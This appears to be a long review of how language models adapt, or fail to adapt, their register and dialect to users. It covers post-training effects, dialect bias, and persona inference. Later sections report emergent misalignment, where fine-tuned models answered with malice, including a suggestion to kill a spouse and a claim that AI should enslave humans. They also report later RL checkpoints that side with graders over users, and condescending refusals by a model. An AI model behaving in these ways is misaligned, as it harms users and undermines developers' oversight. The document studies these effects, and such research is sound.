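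The step from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization is easier to interpret because the format stays the same. During that step, convergence toward informal wording fell in all ten families and toward British spelling in nine. Kou and colleagues also compared the first and last versions of 12 other models, and convergence toward informal wording fell in every one.

Formal requests were an exception. OLMo-2-7B still scored 0.141 on them after preference optimization, so it responded much more to a user's formality than to informality. This resembles the upward convergence that Giles and colleagues describe in people. It also suggests that post-training hadn't made every reply as formal as possible, since the model still wrote more formally when the user did.

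On these requests, the base model barely matched African American English, so post-training had little to remove. But the requests were constructed by rules that inserted dialect features, and the results differed on real tweets in African American English. On those, the base model scored 0.150 in the chat format and 0.080 when it continued the text, though only 0.003 when it continued a transcript. None of the five model families tested on the tweets scored above 0.017 at any stage of post-training. Post-training may therefore have removed more of this matching than the results on the constructed requests suggest.

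Prompting OLMo-2-7B to match the user's style did little to restore its use of African American English. Its score for the dialect rose only from 0.001 to 0.003, compared with a rise from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling. The model could use the dialect, but apparently only when the prompt named it.

### What an update favours

Post-training could make dialect less probable for all users equally, or reduce it most for the users who write in it. In both cases, the resulting model may answer everybody in standard English. To distinguish the two, Kou and colleagues measured how each training stage changed the probabilities of two versions of the same reply, one in standard English and one that matched the user's variety.

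They first calculated r, the change in a reply's log-probability per token from one stage to the next. The matching bonus is

[r(matched) − r(standard)] for a user of the variety − [r(matched) − r(standard)] for a user of standard English

The subtraction removes any general change in how probable dialect is. Suppose that when the user writes African American English, an update changes r by −0.030 for the matched reply and +0.010 for the standard one. The difference is −0.040. If the corresponding difference for a user of standard English is −0.022, the bonus is −0.040 − (−0.022) = −0.018.

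Kou and colleagues found a bonus of −0.018 per token for African American English in OLMo-2-7B's preference stage. Over a 100-token reply, this adds up to −1.8, which means the odds of the matched reply over the standard one fall by a factor about six times larger for a user who writes the dialect than for one who doesn't.

The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten families, while the bonus for British and Australian spelling was usually positive or near zero. After adjusting for the length of the replies and how probable they were beforehand, Kou and colleagues found that the preference stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families.

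This is consistent with the fall in British spelling in the models' replies, because the finding compares varieties, and an update can favour British spelling over Singlish without making British spelling common. The two measures also differ, since the bonus comes from the probabilities of fixed replies and the convergence ratio comes from the replies the model writes.

Kou and colleagues found the effect in all ten families, but they added this analysis after registering their plan. In their planned analysis, the effect went in the same direction in nine families and was statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern.

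The comparison also mixes status with type of feature, since the prestigious varieties differ in spelling and the stigmatized ones in grammar and vocabulary. An update might favour spelling changes whatever the status of the people who use them. Evidence from Singlish particles, such as "lah", weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out. The particles are small additions that don't change the grammar, yet their bonus had the opposite sign to that of British spelling in seven families.

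Even before post-training, OLMo-2-7B tended to match more prestigious varieties more closely. The base model's matching had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the order of prestige that the researchers had taken from studies of people's attitudes. The correlation was 0.85 after preference optimization, but this rise means little because, with so few varieties, nearly every model gets one of these two values. The gap in convergence between the prestigious and stigmatized groups shrank from 0.230 to 0.087 because the model came to match hardly anybody.

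The selective updates also can't come from a large number of rejected dialect replies. Automatic detectors found dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data, and a human check suggested that the true share is even lower. When a prompt contained African American English, the preferred and rejected replies used equal amounts of it 87% of the time. The model may instead learn a general style from the training pairs that is further from African American English than from British English, though the study didn't test this.

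### Training a model to match its user

As a first remedy, Kou and colleagues added one-sided pairs to the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model. In each pair, the preferred reply used the user's dialect and the rejected reply was the same text in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect. With 60,000, a third of the preference data, the model began to match users' dialect on features it hadn't been trained on, but it also used dialect with people who wrote in standard English.

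Their calibrated accommodation pairs are meant to prevent this imposition, as well as caricature.

| What the pair discourages | Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adaptation | In dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Standard English |
| Too much adaptation | In dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Dialect in every sentence |
| Imposition | In standard English | Standard English | Dialect in every sentence |

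Half of the 60,000 pairs discouraged too little adaptation, and the other two kinds made up a quarter each. The pairs contained only some features of African American English and Singlish, so the researchers could test the model on other features and on two other varieties, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. They also trained a control model on pairs of standard replies.

| Result | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
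|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features not in the pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for users of standard English | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Singlish in replies, as a multiple of the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English in replies, as a multiple of the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words when the prompt asks for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

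The calibrated pairs raised convergence without adding dialect for people who hadn't used it or lowering scores on a test of instruction following. They raised convergence much more than the one-sided pairs did, but the difference is partly an artefact, because the researchers had built the one-sided pairs before fixing a formatting problem. When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs in the same way as the calibrated ones, they raised convergence slightly more (0.201 above the control, against 0.173). But the model's replies to Singlish users then contained about ten times as much Singlish as the users' own messages, so the main benefit of calibration is that it limits how much dialect the model uses.

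Kou and colleagues also left out each of the two kinds of restraining pair in turn. Without the pairs against too much adaptation, convergence rose by 0.583, but the model used over seven dialect features per 100 words even when the prompt asked for standard English. Without the pairs against imposition, convergence rose by only 0.008. This may be because only those added pairs had a standard-English request, and so only they taught the model to base its use of dialect on the user's wording.

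Supervised fine-tuning on the matched replies had no effect on convergence either. Kou and colleagues conclude that the model has to compare better and worse replies. But the fine-tuned model then went through preference optimization on pairs of standard replies, which may have erased what it had learned.

The calibrated pairs met two of the five criteria the researchers had set before seeing the results, by raising convergence and preserving instruction following. They missed the calibration criterion, mainly because replies to users of African American English contained only 17% as much of the dialect as the users' messages did. They also missed the tracking criterion, which required the model to respond more strongly to changes in how much Singlish a user wrote than a model trained on one-sided pairs did. The one-sided model responded more strongly because it overshot, so missing this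 criterion isn't much of a fault.

In the remaining failure, which is the most serious, the model still used dialect when a user asked for standard English. Many speakers want to choose when a model uses their dialect, so a method that overrides their choice isn't ready for a product.

It also had little effect on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Convergence rose by 0.017, just short of the 0.02 the researchers had required, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. The study is good evidence that training can discourage imposition in one small model, but it doesn't show that the method works more widely.

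### How a chatbot can over-converge and still ignore dialect

Blevins found that ChatGPT converges toward its users more than people do, while Kou and colleagues found that post-trained models hardly match their users' language varieties. A single reply can show both patterns. When a user wrote in African American English about a sister and a cancelled budget, OLMo-2-1B replied with advice that included the heading "Talk to Your Sister". Repeating the user's nouns would raise a score like Blevins's, but the reply doesn't converge toward the user's dialect, since it contains no "y'all" and none of the user's grammar.

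The two studies count different features. Blevins counted function words and common nouns, including those the model copied from the user. Kou and colleagues counted features that distinguish one variety from another and left out copied phrases. When they applied Blevins's measure for function words to OLMo-2-7B's replies, the scores for dialect requests and their standard versions differed by less than 0.01. A model could match every user's pronouns and negatives closely and still respond to the two versions in the same way.

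The two studies also use different baselines. Blevins compared ChatGPT with people, while Kou and colleagues compared a model's replies to two versions of the same request and didn't test how people would answer them. Most people who don't speak African American English presumably wouldn't use it to answer a stranger who does, so a ratio near zero isn't necessarily lower than a person's.

Results on post-training mostly agree. In an earlier experiment, Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models. They also studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in real multi-turn conversations, whereas Kou and colleagues studied mostly newer, open models answering one request at a time.

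### Raters and graders as the audience

After preference optimization, nearly all the open models converged less toward informal wording and British spelling, although dialect was rare in the data that Kou and colleagues checked. Bell's theory suggests considering the audience. People adjust to listeners by watching how they respond, but in preference optimization and reinforcement learning, only the reactions of a rater or an automatic grader change the model. When the model writes a condolence note to a colleague or a complaint to an airline, the intended recipient never sees the text being graded.

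A grader can shape a model's style even if the model has no information about the grader, much as a house style may have shaped how Bell's newsreaders spoke. Graders' preferences may also differ from readers'. Kou and colleagues summarize research showing that reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices, tend to give higher scores to longer answers, lists, bold text and emojis, and that they give lower scores to African American English. People and model judges have also rated fluent answers above factually correct ones. A condolence note with a bold heading and three bullet points could therefore score well in training but upset its recipient.

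Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly uniform habit. Suppose a share p of raters prefer a standard reply to one that matches the user. In the usual mathematical model of preference optimization, the odds that a fully trained model gives the standard reply are

odds after training = odds before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If 70% of raters prefer the standard reply and the model begins with even odds, β = 1 produces standard replies 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, which developers often use, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1. Real training usually stops well before this point, but the formula shows how a model's style could narrow even when almost a third of raters would have chosen differently.

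A grader that checks only whether a sum is correct does not reward one wording over another. This fits the small effect of reinforcement learning on OLMo-2-7B, since that stage used tasks with checkable answers. But when training rewarded DeepSeek's R1-Zero for results and not readability, its reasoning traces became hard to read.

Some models may adapt to what they have learned about their grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded to copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They found that copies from later in the run sided with the grader over users or developers more often, even on coding style.

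Supervised fine-tuning also affects style, though it involves no raters or graders. OLMo-2-7B's convergence toward British spelling had already fallen by about 30% after this stage. The people who write or select the fine-tuning examples also have readers in mind, who may be very different from the eventual users.

If graders act as the audience, a developer could change a model's register by changing who grades it or what they are told. Raters could see a description of the intended reader beside the two replies, or the intended readers could do the grading, with patients choosing between letters to patients and consultants choosing between notes. This would cost more than using one panel for everything. It would probably be most worthwhile for messages to third parties, because general raters are least likely to resemble the people who read those messages.

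## What may change with the audience and what should not

If patients chose between draft letters during training, some would probably prefer the ones that left out bad news. A model trained on their choices would please its readers but serve them worse. A model should therefore adapt the wording of a message to its audience much more freely than the substance, though the two can be hard to separate.

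*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should receive when relevant, whatever their apparent age or expertise. The model can still vary its vocabulary, tone and level of detail. The paper proposes the floor for advice on quitting smoking, where official guidance states which treatments work. For most requests, nobody has listed the core facts in advance.

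### Restating two replies in the same style

Researchers can also test this without such a list. They restate two replies written for different readers in the same neutral style, then compare the facts, the advice, the warnings, and how far the model was willing to help. Any differences that remain are in substance rather than wording. They are acceptable if there is a reason for them, such as what each reader already knows, can do or is at risk of, but a reader's dialect or politics is not such a reason.

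The doctor's two messages about the spoiled blood sample pass this test. Both say that damaged cells made the result unreliable and that the blood test needs repeating. Only the patient needs reassuring, so the letter adds that the result doesn't mean anything is wrong. The note gives the reading and warns against treating it yet, because only the consultant could start treatment. The letter would fail if it said that the first result was normal, however kindly the doctor put it.

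In an example from *PHAX* (2025), a framework for explaining AI recommendations in public health, a clinician reads that trial data show a vaccine to be 92% effective, while a patient reads that it "has helped many people like you stay safe". The patient's version would also be true of a much less effective vaccine. A plain sentence could keep the substance: "In the trial, people who had the vaccine were about 90% less likely to get ill."

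Adaptation often goes beyond translation in this way. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), the claims in explanations of the same scan for a doctor and for a patient didn't necessarily overlap. *RephQA* (2025) warns that oversimplifying medical text can remove its qualifiers. Whoever restates the replies therefore has to keep words like "usually", since "this is usually harmless" and "this is harmless" give different advice. The comparison can also miss a difference in emphasis. A warning in the last line of a long reply would still appear in the restatement, but many readers of the reply would never reach it.

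### Hard cases

Suppose a nine-year-old asks about an antibiotic that very rarely causes a severe allergic reaction. The reply can leave out the name of the reaction and how rare it is, because a parent decides whether the child takes the medicine. It should keep the part the child may have to act on: "If your lips or tongue swell up, tell a grown-up straight away." A reply to the parent needs to include the reaction's name and how rare it is, as well as the warning signs and what to do about them.

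Teenagers make more of their own decisions. In April and May 2026, Yousefi and colleagues asked six models four questions about giving up smoking. Each question followed one of twelve introductions, such as "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist" (a lung specialist). The introductions combined four ages with three levels of claimed expertise. The researchers repeated the experiment with a system prompt that set a minimum of facts for replies, which gave 2,880 replies in all. A program checked whether each reply mentioned prescription drugs and six other kinds of basic fact.

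| Model | Replies to 16-year-olds that named prescription drugs | Replies to 40-year-olds that did | Replies to 16-year-olds that did, with the floor | Basic facts for experts minus those for novices, without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 78% | 100% | −0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 97% | 97% | −1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 93% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 65% | 87% | −0.34 |
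| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 88% | 83% | +0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 98% | 75% | −0.52 |

Age partly justifies the gap in the first two columns. American regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents, and according to official guidance, there is too little evidence to judge whether treatment helps this age group. But a reply can name a drug and explain why a doctor may not prescribe it to a 16-year-old. The program counted a drug's name whether the reply recommended the drug or advised against it, so the percentages can't show how often a model gave such an explanation. For the same reason, the higher figures with the floor aren't clearly an improvement, and the researchers recommend a floor that takes age into account.

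An expert doesn't need basic terms explained, so a shorter explanation is fine. Leaving out a warning is riskier, because a claim of expertise doesn't reliably show what someone has in mind at that moment. As Yousefi and colleagues point out, a lung specialist who smokes may know that a drug exists without ever having looked into taking it. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer of the seven basic facts. One reply to the lung specialist contained only two of them and discussed the shame that doctors feel about smoking.

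These counts don't show that experts got less information overall. The Claude models' replies to experts were about as long as those to novices, so other material presumably replaced the basics. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. Still, somebody who asks how to stop smoking wants the main treatments mentioned, and one line about them would probably not offend a specialist.

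A doctor softening a diagnosis can change the order and pace of the news, but not the diagnosis itself. "The biopsy found cancer. It's small, and we can treat it" is gentle and complete. "The biopsy found something we'd like to keep an eye on" leaves the patient unable to decide sensibly about treatment. Some patients don't want to hear a survival estimate, so a model could offer to share it and let the patient decide.

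Matching a user's political language is difficult because some of it contains claims. Suppose one user asks whether "the green lobby" has exaggerated how much of recent global warming people caused, and another asks why "the deniers" won't admit that people caused it. A model could speak casually to both, but it should tell both that people caused nearly all of it. It also shouldn't adopt either label, since each implies a judgement of the people it describes. Restating the replies would show whether a model gave the two users different answers, or called the same answer "contested" for only one of them.

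### The same choice in different kinds of writing

A model's choices can also change with the kind of text it is writing, even if the prompt says nothing about the user. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Filip Trhlik and colleagues tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The study used five deployment contexts. Four were writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script), and the fifth was a neutral context in which the prompt contained only the question. For the writing tasks, the prompt named the task before the question and told the model after the question to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

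The first experiment covered 15 countries and six questions, including which of two countries has better vibes, is more democratic or has a higher life expectancy. Every pair of contexts was compared for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues also tested smaller changes on Llama 3.3 70B. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons when the context changed, 10% when the prompt was paraphrased, and 5% when the temperature, which controls how random the output is, changed. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the threshold they used, so temperature seems to have had little or no effect.

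In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving $1 million, or stopping an AI's shutdown. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility score for each outcome in each context, with "no change" fixed at zero. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their scores. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

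That factor compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also magnify small changes in scores near zero. If one outcome's score varies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another's between 0.1 and 0.3, their exchange rate can be anything from 3 to 11, although neither score changes by more than 0.2. The broad order of the outcomes was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts.

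Some of the changes in ranking still concern safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

Shifts like these could be good writing. A vlog script is written in the voice of the person who will read it out, and a vlogger just back from Peru might well say that it has better vibes than Switzerland. A model can write this line without any change in its own preferences, just as a novelist can write opinions they don't share. The prompts also instructed the model to reason within the task, which is practically a request for lines like this.

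This defence doesn't apply to life expectancy, which is the same in a vlog as in a news report. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on that question differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of contexts. These shifts may have been small, since the average gap in rank between countries of the Global North and the Global South moved by only 0.4 positions between contexts on the two factual questions, compared with 1.9 on the four subjective ones.

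The design can't show whether a model's values are unstable or it is writing to suit a role. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. A follow-up could have the model finish the vlog script and then answer the same question outside it, as advice to the user. If that advice stayed the same after every kind of writing, the shifts within the writing would look like role-playing. The follow-up could also put a practical decision within each task, such as how to divide a charity's budget. A shift in that decision would matter whatever caused it, because the money would go to different people.

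A developer who tests values only with questions that give no context is still measuring them in one particular register, a rather essay-like one. Answers to the neutral prompt were formal and the most hedged, and the neutral context's utility rankings differed from those of the other contexts more than any except Reddit's. All five models also favoured the Global North more in the neutral context than on average.

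### Judgements about people who write in dialect

A model may also draw conclusions about people from how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise method, in which linguists play recordings in two languages or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race.

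In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, language models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. They also matched writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Larger models showed more of this prejudice. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit descriptions of African Americans more favourable but had no clear effect on what they associated with the dialect.

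A model that screens job applicants by their writing would make a similar kind of judgement, although no court decides cases this way. Later studies have found bias in the same direction in newer models, though its size is less certain. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 tweets in African American English that already had standard English versions, and used a language model to translate the standard versions into Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Ten open models then assessed the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured the log-probability of adjectives such as "unstable" and "reliable". African American English raised the log-probability of negative adjectives by 0.154 on average, making them about 17% more probable (e^0.154 ≈ 1.17). Nigerian Pidgin raised it by 0.123, making them about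 13% more probable.

These effects were only modestly larger than those of a trivial change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Opposite adjectives also became more probable together, as when Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" for roommates. This suggests that some of the effect reflects the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text. The adjectives that increased most are better evidence of a stereotype. For Pidgin, they included "corrupt" for tenants and "foreign" for neighbours.

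Nigerian Standard English had the opposite effect, making negative adjectives less probable in all three roles. The models therefore seem to respond to a variety's prestige as well as to its association with Black speakers. Abdullah and Orji write that the models penalized this variety in neighbours and roommates, but they based that conclusion on an average of good and bad adjectives together. That average falls when bad adjectives become less probable, so a lower average doesn't show a penalty.

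The problem also occurs in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models associated dialect speakers with being uneducated, and that larger models in a family were more biased than smaller ones.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that bias against African American English was worse when a model judged two tweets together than when it judged each alone. Fine-tuning reduced the average disparity for tweets judged alone, but did not consistently reduce it for tweets judged side by side. This complicates measuring register, because model judges detect fine differences better when they compare two replies. A developer using such comparisons should check separately that the judge doesn't score replies lower for using dialect.

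### Answers to people who seem less educated

A user can also get a worse answer because of who they seem to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education or limited English than when the prompt had no biography. The drops on the science questions were smaller, and not all were statistically significant.

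Claude refused almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking. In one, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so the substance of its responses clearly differed. However, the biographies were unnatural, and the researchers acknowledge that some were caricatures.

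In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, added a question to the end of each, and compared the answers given to different groups of users. The questions covered medicine, law, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed their answers to more than half the questions for some groups and topics. On political facts, the models were more likely to give older users answers that fit a conservative view and younger users answers that fit a liberal one.

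The "more than half" figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers chose medical and legal questions on which each model was uncertain, and the largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. Different groups may also have talked about different subjects, which could have influenced the next answer as much as their style did.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) controlled the content more closely. They had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at four levels of skill on each of five dimensions, such as organization and vocabulary, and gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. One step up on a dimension went with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes,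 but requests with weaker organization or vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses.

One of the five dimensions was content, or how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any writer less to work with. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better replies, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The study is therefore evidence of a small disadvantage for less fluent users, but it does not show that every kind of error contributes to it.

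A user's tone can affect a model's accuracy too. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones. GPT-5-nano got 82.4% right when the questions had no introduction and 71.2% when they followed a threat. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best after a threat, scoring 1.3 percentage points higher than on neutral questions. No tone was best for every model, but some models may answer a rude or frightened user less accurately.

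Dialect doesn't always make answers worse. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. They almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English or Singlish, and their replies were slightly closer to the original text, though also more negative about some topics. The African American English instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its exaggerated informality may have caused some of the effect.

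The smoking study clearly shows that models from 2026 still give different information to users who state their age or expertise. When only the users' wording differs, the newer evidence shows small and inconsistent differences in answer quality, mostly in open models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found large differences in refusals, but only in one model from 2024, and the smoking study didn't find the same pattern. The models in that study did send novices to a doctor or other authority more often than they sent experts, but a careful pharmacist might do the same.

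### Keeping identity out of the content

The factual floor is easy to apply, since it needs only a system prompt. It narrowed the gap between replies to teenagers and replies to adults in all six models, but it didn't improve every reply. Grok 4.3's replies shrank by about half, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, even though the prompt included an instruction to mention them.

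*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the content from the wording in advance. The paper starts with Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy on questions about common misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 stated user identities. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity distinguished true answers from false ones about equally well for each identity. The model therefore seems to have encoded the same information each time but used it differently.

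Their method first removes any mention of the user's identity that doesn't affect the right answer, so "I'm a senior citizen" would be removed from a question about the boiling point of water but kept in one about pensions. The model then answers the edited question. If the developer wants a personal style, the model rewrites that answer for the user, and a final check discards the rewrite if its meaning has changed. Without the optional rewrite, the method reduced variation between identities by 77% on average across four tests and three models. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable, and it increased the variation on a test of harmful requests.

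The first step looks for explicit descriptions of the user, so a request in dialect would pass through it unchanged. A developer could have the model restate such requests in standard English before answering, then put the reply into whatever register suits the user. But a restatement can lose part of what the user meant. In African American English, "he be late" means he is usually late, and a model that restated it as "he is late" would answer a different question.

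## Whether register competence goes with norm-following

In people, skill with register is no guarantee of good conduct, since a fraudster needs it to imitate a bank's letters, and plenty of honest people write badly. It could still be a useful sign in language models, because the same training shapes both how they write and how they behave. If models that choose suitable wording also tend to tell the truth and respect privacy, a developer could learn something about a model's conduct from its writing, and training it in register might improve that conduct too.

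Three hypotheses about the relationship make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Correlation across all models | Correlation among equally capable models | Effect on conduct of training that changes only style |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability drives both | Positive | About zero | None, unless the training damages the model's abilities |
| Both rest on an inference about who is speaking and in what situation | Positive | Positive | Conduct shifts to suit the new style |
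| They are separate skills | About zero | About zero | None |

A model's size doesn't determine how well its register fits, which counts against the capability hypothesis, even though stronger models do better on most tests. Post-training also seems to weaken the link between register competence and norm-following. Developers use it largely to make models safer and more honest, but it makes them write less like people and match their users less.

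Register competence and norm-following might depend on the same inference about the reader. Suppose a user mentions being treated for depression and later asks for an email telling their manager why a report is late. The model has to consider that the reader is the user's manager, both to choose a suitable tone and to leave out the diagnosis. If it wrote as though to a close friend, it could easily get both wrong. On the separate-skills hypothesis, however, a model learns the tone from examples of office emails and the discretion from examples about privacy, so it could master either without the other.

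### Style as evidence about the speaker

The shared-inference hypothesis treats wording as evidence of who is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

p(speaker | text) = p(text | speaker) × p(speaker) / p(text)

Here p(speaker) is the probability of a kind of speaker before the text appears, and p(text | speaker) is how likely that speaker is to produce the text. Dividing by p(text) makes the probabilities of all the speakers add up to 1. The guess about whether a passage comes from Wikipedia or Reddit works the same way, with a source in place of a speaker.

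The invented figures below show what a model might infer about an assistant from one answer with unrequested swearing, or from one piece of code with an unrequested security flaw.

| Speaker | Probability beforehand | Chance of swearing | Probability after swearing | Chance of a security flaw | Probability after a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite professional | 97% | 1% | 45% | 1% | 65% |
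| Good-natured person who swears a lot | 2% | 50% | 46% | 1% | 1% |
| Malicious person | 1% | 20% | 9% | 50% | 34% |

For the good-natured person, the product after swearing is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0100. It is 0.0097 for the professional and 0.0020 for the malicious person, and the three add up to 0.0217. The good-natured person's probability is therefore 0.0100/0.0217, or 46%.

Both answers make malice more likely, but the security flaw does so far more, because hardly anyone else would add one. More swearing wouldn't keep raising the probability of malice. If each answer counted as separate evidence, then after ten answers with swearing the speaker would almost certainly be the good-natured person, who is the most likely of the three to swear. If the user had asked for swearing and all three speakers would comply 90% of the time, the probabilities would stay at 97%, 2% and 1%, because the swearing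 would be equally likely from each speaker.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this reasoning to training. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. For a training example with input x and output y, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. The calculation in the table is not meant as a literal description of training.

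If they are right, training a model in a new style should affect its conduct only to the extent that its training text associates that style with a certain kind of person. That association can be an unfair stereotype. Models already link African American English with crime and low-status jobs, so training one to write in the dialect could in principle change its conduct.

### A model trained to swear

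A small 2025 experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, tested whether changing only a model's style affects how it behaves. Its author had noticed that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 wouldn't swear unless directly told to, even when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, which is itself a register failure.

The author collected a model's answers to requests for information about random Wikipedia topics, then had another model reword them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the results and rejected any that were hostile to the reader, insulted a group of people or added speculation, which left about 2,000 answers. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these and fine-tuned a comparison model on the original answers.

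Both models then answered eight open-ended questions from earlier research, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values. In a trial run, the judge marked down harmless swearing. For example, it gave 10 to an enthusiastic, profane description of the seed vault on Svalbard, which the model had written for a user who complained of being bored. Switching to another judge and telling it that profanity was acceptable reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

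The author therefore read the 75 lowest-rated answers by hand and found that ten were clearly malicious and two were merely selfish. The comparison model had produced no malicious answers. Many of the other low-rated answers were rude, incoherent or politically radical, but not malevolent. As ruler of the world, for instance, the model proposed a global minimum wage. The author thought all 75 were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot". These results roughly match the prediction from the invented figures of a large shift toward a coarse but mostly harmless speaker and a small shift toward malice.

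The experiment is too small to show how much swearing affects conduct. It used one model with 8 billion parameters, and one person reviewed the answers by hand, with relatives checking ten of the ratings. That person almost certainly knew which model had written the answers. The author read only the worst-rated answers, so ten out of 75 is not the rate of malice among all of them. The model also became less coherent, so some of the change may reflect damage to its abilities, which would be consistent with the capability hypothesis.

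The profanity result also has not been replicated. *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a later set of notes by the same author, confirms that the result comes from a single training run. A commenter pointed out that such results can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. The author plans to test other models and other stigmatized ways of speaking, such as African American English.

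Of the 75 answers the judge rated worst, 63 were neither malicious nor selfish on a human reading. A benchmark that relied on this judge would have greatly exaggerated how badly the model behaved, because the judge marked answers down for their style. An unusual register could lower a model's conduct score in the same way, even if its conduct were perfect.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow style other than swearing can also weaken its safety behaviour.

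### Insecure code

The eight questions came from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data behaves badly in a broad range of contexts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before. It suggested that a user tired of her husband consider having him killed, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

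The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate in the original research was 6% on a longer, preregistered set of 48 questions.

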